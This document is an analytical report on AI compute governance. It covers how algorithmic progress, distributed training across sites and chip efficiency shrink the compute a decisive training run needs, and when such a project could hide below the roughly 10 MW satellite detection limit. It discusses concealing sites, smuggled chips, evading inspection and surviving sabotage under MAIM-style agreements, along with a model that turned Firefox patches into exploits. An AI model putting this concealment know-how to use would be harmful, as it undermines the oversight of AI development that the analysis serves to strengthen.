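FLOP = h(spending)

performance = a(FLOP)

The price performance of hardware (h) and the efficiency of the methods (a) both improve over time. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same money also buys more performance each year (the performance effect).

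Suppose three developers can train models with up to 5e26, 5e25 and 5e24 FLOP, and everyone's training methods become ten times as efficient each year. At first, only the largest developer can reach a capability that takes 5e26 FLOP. The second reaches it after one year and the smallest after two. By then, however, the largest can train a model that would have taken 5e28 FLOP with the original methods, and the smallest still has a hundredth of the largest developer's compute.

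The example assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the new methods and that nobody uses anyone else's model. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some methods private, which widens their lead, although published weights and espionage narrow it.

The value of a lead depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing and latecomers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. In algorithmic trading, a trader who is only slightly faster than the others can profit from price differences before they do. A strategic capability might resemble either case.

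Scher and Thiergart consider how both effects change the amount of compute inspectors have to watch. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who want to catch anyone training to a fixed capability must therefore watch smaller and smaller clusters. If they care only about the most capable models at any given time, watching the developers with the most compute may be enough. Scher and Thiergart say this could mean only the world's 50 largest datacentres in favourable conditions, but they think inspectors will more likely need to monitor much more compute over time.

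### The largest sites keep growing

Efficiency gains do not appear to have reduced the leaders' demand for compute. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site rose more than ninefold in less than two years.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
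| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google, Goodnight | 2 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

If builders finish the planned sites on time, the growth would slow only a little, from doubling every seven months to doubling every eight or nine. Power will probably grow more slowly than computing capacity. The largest site Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about 2,263 MW of computing hardware, 2.2 times as much as New Carlisle has now. Hyperion would draw only 1,632 MW, or about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent if the estimates of its power and capacity refer to the same stage of construction.

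These sites are weaker evidence for the relative meaning than their size suggests. Companies build them partly to serve customers and may divide one site among many users and tasks, so their growth does not show that a decisive model would need a whole site.

The largest Chinese site in the same data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. It could complete a run of 5e26 FLOP in about 111 days, while Colossus 2, with the 1.1 million H100-equivalents projected for mid-2026, could do so in 13 days. Zhangbei is large enough to develop a capability that takes 5e26 FLOP, but far too small to keep up with a rival that uses all of Colossus 2.

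### Open models follow closely behind

Anyone can download open-weight models, so they are a test of how far capabilities spread. According to Epoch AI, the best ones have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The gap is about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, performed about as well as Grok 4 with far less training compute. It scored 148 on the index and took an estimated 5.8e24 FLOP to train. Grok 4 had scored 147 six and a half months earlier with about 5e26 FLOP, 86 times as much. Training Kimi K2.5 in 100 days would have taken about 1,700 H100-equivalents, compared with 145,000 for Grok 4.

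The comparison makes Kimi look more efficient than it is. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative and suspects that the model was inefficient for its size. GPT-5, which scored 150, took an estimated 6.6e25 FLOP, only 11 times as much as Kimi, though that estimate is also speculative. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling its Claude models.

Open-weight models lag closed ones by more than four months on some kinds of work. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag on hacking tests at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.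 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October result in which GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tests. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown, but there is little sign that it is disappearing.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used June 2026 scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. The lag measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level, and the follower may take longer than that to reach the leaders' present level. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly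 less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### How compute turns into a lead

A simple formula relates a follower's shortage of compute to its lag, if everyone has equally good methods and the leader's effective compute grows at a steady rate:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth of the leader's effective compute)

Effective compute at the frontier has grown about 14-fold a year, according to an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 10 months behind, and one with a hundredth about 21 months behind. Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of GPT-5's compute, yet open-weight models are only four months behind on average, the lag expected with a bit less than half of the leader's compute. On this rough calculation, distillation and copying reduce the compute needed about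 fourfold, close to the several-fold reduction that Epoch AI attributes to distillation.

The lag probably cannot fall much further by the same means. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which Epoch AI estimates takes around three months. The leader can also copy the follower. If both benefit equally from a new method, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. A follower could take the lead only with better methods than the leader's.

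### The case for a fixed bar

The success of some dangerous tasks depends more on the physical world than on how good a rival's model is. A pathogen does not become less deadly because the other side has better AI. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Specialised models can also take little compute to train. An early version of AlphaFold took about 1e20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

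In a more recent example from computer security, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker needed only a model good enough to work out the flaw before the update arrived, even if better models existed.

The strongest objection to a fixed bar is that the leader reaches it first and can use its lead to remove the danger. A state whose models find flaws months before anyone else's could repair its own systems before a weaker model could exploit them. A model that would have been decisive for the first state might then be of little use to the second. No AI contest between states has tested this, and the Firefox result suggests how it could fail, because somebody had already written the repair but it had not reached users.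 The objection is therefore good for systems that a state can update quickly, but weak for biological weapons or for old military equipment that takes years to replace.

### The case for a rising bar

In many contests the opponent adapts. Better models help network defenders as well as attackers, and a state that uses AI to plan operations or design weapons competes against a state doing the same. More compute also lets the leader run more automated researchers, so an early lead could grow.

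The commercial market is a partial example of a rising bar. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Customers still pay for the best model even though one that matches last year's best is very cheap. A state that feared falling behind would probably be even more willing to pay for the best model, because it cares less about cost.

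A relative definition of "decisive" fails if extra ability stops mattering. Once two states can each disable the other's power grid, the one with the better model may gain little from being able to do it faster. Commercial AI use also shows signs of such ceilings. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. A model that is somewhat behind can now be a workable choice for those tasks.

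A lead must also last long enough to use. If an army needs two years to build a new capability into its forces, a model four months ahead of a rival's may bring no military advantage before the rival has a similar one. This is the most serious objection to the relative meaning, though it would be much weaker if AI systems could do this work themselves or turn a short research lead into a long one.

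A project usually needs enough compute to reach an ability that matters and enough to stay ahead of any rival who could counter it, so the larger requirement determines its size. Where no defence works, only the first requirement applies. Better methods reduce that requirement every year, while the second depends on what rivals can still train, which an agreement or an attack could change quickly.

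### When a small hidden project could matter

A hidden project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 10 MW and could complete a run of about 3.5e25 FLOP in 100 days. The table compares that run with the largest training effort the project would have to beat, using Colossus 2's projected capacity for the largest site and an illustrative cap of 1e25 FLOP.

| Situation | Largest rival effort | Hidden project's relative size |
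|---|---|---|
| Open race | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 1/110 |
| Everyone's training capped at 1e25 FLOP | 2,900 H100-equivalents for 100 days | 3.5 times as large |
| Sites exposed and working | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 1/110 |
| Exposed sites disabled | Whatever project survives | Possibly the largest |

In an open race, the hidden project could take the lead only if its methods were more than 110 times as efficient as the leader's. At the frontier rate of 3–6× a year, the whole field would need roughly two and a half to four and a half years to make that much progress, and one small group would have to make it in secret. If the project stayed the same size while methods improved 3.5-fold a year and the leader's training compute grew fourfold, it would also fall about six months further behind each year, even as its own models improved. Such a project matters mainly for tasks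 that require a fixed level of capability and have no good defence.

A cap on everyone's training removes the competition that made small projects unimportant. A hidden project then has to beat only the cap, which it can do with less than a hundredth of the chips at the largest site. If the lawful developers all stop at 1e25 FLOP, a violator with the same methods and 3.5 times as much compute has the best model in the world. Scher and Thiergart add that developers have no reason to hide large runs while they are legal, but that a violator would under a ban.

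Lawful developers can still improve their methods under the cap, so their models get better too, and a hidden project that stays below the cap gains no lead from its secrecy. The agreement fares worse if it also forbids a particular dangerous ability, because the ban acts as an artificial performance ceiling. Lawful developers stop at that ability even when better methods would take them further, while the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues warn that during a long pause more and more developers would become able to train the dangerous models, and that preventing this might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

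The lawful side could still run far more copies of its models, which Pilz and colleagues think could support a strong defence even if the models were no better. A violator's lead in training therefore matters most for tasks where a few copies of a better model can do what a million copies of a slightly worse one cannot.

An agreement that only keeps sites exposed to sabotage, as under MAIM, lets the race continue. While the large sites are running, a hidden project is as far behind as it would be without an agreement. The hidden project matters once sabotage has been carried out, because the rival effort it has to beat may then be gone.

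How much the hidden project gains depends on how long the large sites stay out of action. In six months, it could perform about 6e25 FLOP. If the other side then repaired a site as large as Colossus 2, that site could match this total in less than two days. A cyberattack that shuts down a cooling system for a few weeks therefore gives a small reserve almost no lead. Missile strikes that destroy buildings and chips on both sides could give it a lead of years.

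Even then, it would be slow to advance beyond what was already known. It could train a model at the level of Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days using that model's methods, but a new training run of 5e26 FLOP would take four years. Its most valuable asset might be a copy of the best model trained before the attack. Under the earlier memory assumptions, 10,000 H100s running that model could handle about 17,500 tasks at once, including AI research, without any new training.

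A reserve of this kind would weaken the deterrence that MAIM depends on even before any attack. So under an exposure agreement, a hidden project can be important even if it cannot win the race while the large sites are working.

The surviving hidden project might not be the largest, however. Even if every site that Epoch AI tracks were destroyed, more than half of the world's AI compute would remain, probably more of it in the United States than anywhere else. These chips would outnumber a reserve of 10,000 many times over, but their owners could outcompete the hidden project in training only if they could make many separate sites work on one model.

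## Can the compute that remains be spread over many sites?

Better methods reduce the total compute a project needs. Distributed training, in which several sites train one model over slower links, could also reduce the size of each site. Together, the two could make a project harder to find and stop. However, when sites communicate less often, the model usually learns less from the same compute, and this inefficiency grows with the number of sites.

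### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually give each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the same batch of text. Each group calculates how its text should change the weights, and the groups average their results before any of them takes the next step. This method, called data parallelism, keeps the copies identical. But the groups have to exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights, often every few seconds, for months.

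An ordinary internet connection is far too slow to train a large model across many sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Exchanging a single update over a typical household connection would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 updates in its training run would take about 5,000 years.

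Links between datacentres are much slower than the cables inside a building. *PowerScale* (2026) puts the delay on long-distance networks at tens to hundreds of milliseconds and describes their capacity as limited and variable. Developers who split a model between sites, instead of giving each site a full copy, need a fast connection almost constantly.

### How sites can work alone

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces how often the sites have to exchange updates. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own text for a set number of steps, often 30. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved, average the changes and apply the result to the shared model:

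change at a site = shared weights − site's weights after training alone

new shared weights = shared weights − step size × average change

Every site then starts another round from the new shared weights. In practice, the update also includes part of the changes made to the weights in earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.

Distributed training may lose time while sites wait for updates, and it may lower the model's quality because the sites' copies drift apart while they work alone. A developer can usually make up for lost quality by training for longer, so both losses can be expressed as extra compute.

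### How much quality is lost?

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of 35 million to 10 billion weights, using the same amount of text for both methods. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo; lower is better.

| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
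|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrank as models grew, and it disappeared with two copies. In the largest tests, DiLoCo reduced communication more than 100-fold. But the results for four copies stopped improving at 2.4 billion weights, possibly because Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings for the largest models instead of searching for them.

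Making up even a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the fit by Charles and colleagues, doubling the compute of an ordinary run lowers the loss by only about 3%, so making up a 1.1% higher loss takes about a quarter more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training with eight copies takes about 1.5 times the compute, but it compares this with training a single copy by DiLoCo, which did slightly better than ordinary training.

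The penalty grows with the number of copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 copies of a model with 178 million weights. Every method that reduced communication did worse as the number of copies rose, and the best had a 9.7% higher loss at 128 copies. By the same rough conversion, making up the difference would take about seven times the compute. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the small share of each batch that a copy receives, which gives the copy a poorer estimate of how to change its weights.

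Epoch AI's simple extrapolation from the earlier results gives a factor of six for 10,000 copies. It also gives only about 2.6 for 128, so it looks too optimistic for small models. Larger models would probably lose less, but nobody has published a test of a large model with that many copies.

### Tests across real distances

In the original DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version in which each group of chips works at its own pace and a central program combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for the rest. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as models trained the ordinary way.

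The team also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. The new method kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time. With ordinary training, the figure was 58% if training could continue without the failed chips and 27% if it could not. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so these figures are untested at full scale.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between datacentres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. This is good evidence that distance alone doesn't prevent distributed training, but the model was small by current standards and Google controlled all the sites.

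*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a less successful project on three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the work, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. That is equivalent to about 6% higher loss. The model was small and the supercomputers differed from one another, so the result may have little bearing on a well-funded project. But it shows that sites can spend nearly all their time computing and still produce a noticeably worse model.

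*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public training run over the internet, which produced a model with 72 billion weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and an average of about 17 participants contributed to each update. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of communication, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a much smaller model, the figure was about 82%.

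Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored lower on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in training data and methods. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, so later improvements in methods could have hidden a considerable loss in performance from splitting the run. A fairer test would be to train the same model on the same text in one datacentre, but nobody has done this at full size.

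All of these runs are tiny compared with the largest centralised ones. The table lists their compute, estimated at 6 FLOP per weight for each token of text, alongside Grok 4's.

| Run | Weights | Copies | Training FLOP | Grok 4's compute relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test by Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | up to 4 | 1.2e22 | 40,000× |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, test on a trillion tokens | 5 billion | 8 | 3e22 | 17,000× |
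| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 6e22 | 8,000× |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | about 17 | 4.8e23 | 1,000× |

At the utilisation assumed earlier, training Covenant-72B in 100 days would have taken about 140 H100-equivalents in one room, while training Grok 4 in the same time would have taken 145,000. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that a modest run can be split among a few sites than that a frontier run can be split among many.

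### A few large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet. The companies can build much better links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby datacentre buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training between two datacentres 1,000 km apart.

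Epoch AI studied whether a company could combine 23 sites in the eastern United States into one 10-gigawatt training system. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would connect them. The system could complete a 5e28 FLOP training run, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

In this design, the sites would average their results at every step, as in ordinary training, instead of using DiLoCo, so there would be no loss of quality. This could work because very large runs can use very large batches. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per batch, which would take the sites about five seconds to process. Light would travel the length of the network in about 24 milliseconds, and with enough fibre the whole exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, so training would last at most 5% longer than at a single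 site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacentres.

The batch size is the least certain assumption, because Epoch AI extrapolates it from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the 10-gigawatt run were limited to that size, each step would take about 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would add about 80% to the training time. More fibre could cut the exchange to little more than the time light takes to travel between sites, so the design might still work, but it would cost more.

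Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them. Separate sites require more permits and more complicated engineering, and future training methods might need faster communication. But power could force companies to spread out, since grid connections for more than 200 MW can take over 55 months to process. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) considers distributed training as a way for European governments to use the continent's scattered chips without having to find enough power, or agree on a location, for one giant site. So a state that spreads its chips over several sites may not be trying to hide or protect them.

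The sites in Epoch AI's design would stay visible. Even the smallest would draw 300 MW, and the builders would need permits to lay thousands of kilometres of fibre, mostly along major roads. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* similarly argues that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models.

However, an exposure agreement works only if sites are vulnerable as well as visible. If a project has one campus, a saboteur can stop it by disabling that campus. With eight equal sites and a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, losing one site might remove only an eighth of the computing capacity while the other sites kept training. Google tested the method against ordinary failures, not deliberate attacks, which could hit several sites or the program that combines their updates. Even so, using a few large linked sites could make the threat of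 sabotage a weaker deterrent without hiding any site.

### Many small sites

Training over the internet would use many more sites, each far smaller. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to catch up before 2030 and doubts that internet runs can keep growing this fast.

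The main difficulty is gathering enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to perform a run of about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, only 4% of Grok 4's compute. Bitcoin's network shows that a decentralised system can attract much more investment. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site capable of roughly 3e27 FLOP, but the owners expect to earn money from their equipment.

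Growth in the compute used for internet training may already be slowing. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate internet training would not be catching up with the frontier.

This forecast is a weak guide to what a state could do because it concerns networks that have to attract volunteers or paying participants. A state could buy its own chips and order its staff to cooperate, though using many copies would still reduce quality. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) supports the general conclusion that splitting a run is feasible at some scales, but that the cost rises steeply.

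Some kinds of AI work are much easier to spread out. Separate copies of a finished model can work on different tasks without communicating, so splitting an inference fleet between sites loses little. Reinforcement learning is partly similar, because models can generate attempts at a task in many places and send only the results back for training. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, was trained this way using more than 800 nodes, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself. As developers do more reinforcement learning, they may be able to distribute a larger share of their work.

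### What happens when the total falls as well

Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress and distributed training together among the main difficulties in verifying an AI agreement. The two reinforce each other because a project that needs less compute can use fewer sites, and fewer sites lose less to coordination. Epoch AI's figures for the loss fit a simple rule:

compute needed when split = compute needed at one site × (number of sites)^0.2

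Suppose a run would fill 5.3 sites of a certain size if splitting it caused no loss. By this rule, splitting raises the compute by about half, so the project needs eight sites. If better methods then cut the compute to a third, the run would fill 1.8 sites before any loss, and the project would need two, with a loss of about 15%. The threefold gain in efficiency has reduced the number of sites fourfold. After another threefold gain, the run would fit at one site, with no loss from splitting.

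The rule is rough, and it probably understates the loss when training is spread over many sites. Efficiency may also bring a small disadvantage, because a project that needs less compute may train a smaller model, and smaller models lost more quality when Charles and colleagues split their training. But most of the benefit comes from better methods, whatever the exact penalty. If efficiency makes a project small enough for one modest site, it doesn't need distributed training, and the detection limit determines whether outsiders could find that site.

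Distributed training could also make use of the compute that survives an attack on the largest sites. If 100,000 H100-equivalents remained across eight sites, and splitting the run required 50% more compute, they could train a model about as fast as 67,000 in one place. That is nearly seven times the capacity of a hidden reserve of 10,000. The sites would need working links between them, and if different companies owned the chips, those companies would have to agree on a single model to train. Google's experiments avoided the need for agreement because one company controlled everything, and Covenant-72B avoided it because participants joined a project whose model and rules others had already chosen.

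## When would a decisive project become too small to find?

If the compute that a project needs keeps falling, the project will eventually fit at a site below the detection limit, the size under which outsiders can no longer reliably tell an AI site from an ordinary building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put this limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, for a site whose owner doesn't try to hide it. Combining their figure with the rates of algorithmic progress gives a rough date by which a project of known size would fall below the limit.

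### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, studied agreements that put every large collection of AI chips under monitoring. Such an agreement has to solve three problems: stopping the operators of monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten asked whether each solution would still work once a dangerous training run needed far fewer chips.

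As projects shrink, monitoring known sites loses the least effectiveness. Inspectors check every chip, so a violation that takes 1,000 chips is little harder for them to catch than one that takes 100,000, although enforcement costs more when more people can break the rules. As a last resort, the authorities can cut the power to a known site.

Controlling new chips also remains fairly effective, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A small shipment is easier to divert than a large one, but Koopmanschap and Barten found no size at which tracking would fail.

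They assume that governments have put strict controls in place, and today's controls are much leakier. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export restrictions. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute. Smugglers only had to get past export officials, so many of these chips may be in datacentres visible from above. But even the lowest estimate is 29 times the detection limit, so a government starting an agreement today could not assume that every chip was registered.

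Undeclared chips are harder to find at smaller sites, which leave less evidence and resemble many more buildings. Analysts at Epoch AI look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, and electricity records can show unusually heavy and constant power use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary American businesses also use about as much power as 100 H100-equivalents.

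A smaller site also produces fewer documents and potential informants, since it employs fewer people and attracts less attention. Public records are incomplete even for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that state and local laws differ, so some construction information never becomes public.

If all new chips went to monitored sites, governments would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to find even stocks too small for a decisive run at the time, because they might be large enough two years later. If a decisive run takes 145,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the search would have to find every stock above about 16,000 for the agreement to stay safe for two years. If the requirement falls ninefold a year, it would have to find every stock above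 1,800, which is well below the detection limit.

### How firm is the limit of 10 MW?

Koopmanschap and Barten took the figure from a single open analysis. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that tries to recognise datacentres from above. It found every datacentre in his sample larger than 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten also give engineering reasons to expect datacentres to become less distinctive at around this size.

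Four missed sites can't establish an exact limit. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the analysis shows only that detection is possible at 10 MW, and that observers might find smaller sites with more effort. Intelligence agencies may also have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. The real limit for a site that nobody is hiding is therefore probably lower than 10 MW.

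Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that the range is very uncertain because researchers have barely studied the question. The question matters here because a state that expected sabotage would have a reason to hide its project.

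Production records give a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in existence to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is the most a hidden cluster could contain. The largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller, because some of the missing chips must belong to small companies that have never published what they own.

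Even when observers find a datacentre, they may not know what it is for. Scher and Thiergart think that a datacentre may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and that the images are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. A search at the 10 MW limit would therefore produce hundreds of sites, and governments would need other evidence to decide which to worry about.

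Rivals would also need to decide quickly. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140 MW datacentre online in 122 days. A site of almost exactly that size could complete a run of 5e26 FLOP in 100 days, so a rival would have a little over seven months between the start of construction and the finished model. A smaller site would probably take less time to build.

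### How soon a project would reach the limit

Suppose the compute needed for a capability falls by the same factor every year. The number of chips needed after a given time is then:

chips needed = chips needed at the start ÷ rate^years

Setting this equal to the detection limit and solving for the time gives:

years = ln(start ÷ limit) ÷ ln(rate)

A run of 5e26 FLOP over 100 days takes about 145,000 H100-equivalents, which is 14.5 times the limit of 10,000. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it reaches the limit after about 2.4 years (ln 14.5 / ln 3). The table gives the same calculation for faster rates and for a run 20 times as large, which would take about 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

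| Yearly fall in required compute | From 5e26 FLOP | From 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 9× | 1.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 20× | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 60× | 0.65 years | 1.4 years |

The rates come from the earlier estimates. The 3× rate is the long-standing figure for pre-training, 9× applies to the most efficient models on benchmarks, and 20× and 60× are Scher's forecast and his highest estimate for catch-up progress. The 9× row is closest to the central figure of about 10× for a follower with full access to the field. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4×, which would give 1.9 years from the smaller run and 4.1 from the larger.

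No developer is known to have trained a model with 1e28 FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they will reach that level in mid-2027. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete such a run in a little over six months.

If a model trained that way in mid-2027 proved decisive, a follower could match it from a site at the detection limit by 2032 at the slowest rate in the table, by early 2030 at 9×, and by late 2028 at 60×. Rivals might have several years' warning, provided they knew what the first model could do.

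Starting with a run that needs ten times as much compute delays the date by only 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, one year if it falls ninefold and about seven months if it falls sixtyfold. Because the limit applies to each site, a project that split its run between several sites could fall below the limit sooner, though it would need some extra compute.

### The effect of more efficient chips

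Observers detect a site by its power and heat. The 10 MW limit corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents only while each draws about a kilowatt. As chips become more efficient, the same 10 MW supports more compute.

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, reports that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but also that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) paired the 40% with a doubling time of two years, which is consistent. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much work per watt as the A100, from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. For whole clusters, Epoch AI has assumed 26% a year.

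Including chip efficiency changes the formula slightly:

years = ln(starting power ÷ 10 MW) ÷ ln(rate × yearly gain in chip efficiency)

If methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.4×, the power needed falls 4.2-fold a year. The 5e26 FLOP run then reaches 10 MW after 1.9 years instead of 2.4, and the 1e28 FLOP run after 4.0 years instead of 5.2. If chips improve only 26% a year, the smaller run takes 2.0 years. Chips matter less when methods improve faster. With methods improving 9× a year, better chips bring the smaller run's date forward by about two months, and at 60× by less than three weeks.

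Compute per megawatt varies quite a lot between real sites. According to Epoch AI, 10 MW of computing hardware supports about 7,900 H100-equivalents at the New Carlisle site but 12,400 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A single site's compute per megawatt can also rise faster than chip efficiency improves when its owner adds new chips to old ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Its compute per megawatt would rise 2.7-fold in about two years.

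A secret project might not be able to get the newest chips. Ordinary H100s draw about 1.4 kW each, including servers and cooling, so 10 MW would support only about 7,100 of them. Without any further gain in chip efficiency, the run of 5e26 FLOP would fall below the limit after 1.4 years at the 9× rate, instead of 1.2.

### A check against a known case

The compute required for one capability has already fallen far below the detection limit. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 after six and a half months with a run that would fit on about 1,700 H100-equivalents. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the requirement would take nearly eight months to fall to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

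Grok 4 was probably inefficient, which accounts for much of this gap. GPT-5's estimated training compute would take only 19,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. From there, the requirement would fall to the limit in seven months at 3× a year, or in three and a half months at 9×. Kimi came out about five months after GPT-5, so the forecast is roughly right if it starts from GPT-5 and much too slow if it starts from Grok 4.

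Kimi may have benefited from distillation, which a cut-off project could not use, and models at Grok 4's level have not decided any contest between states. Still, the example suggests that a table based on the largest known run can overstate how long a capability will need a large site.

### Nobody knows the starting requirement

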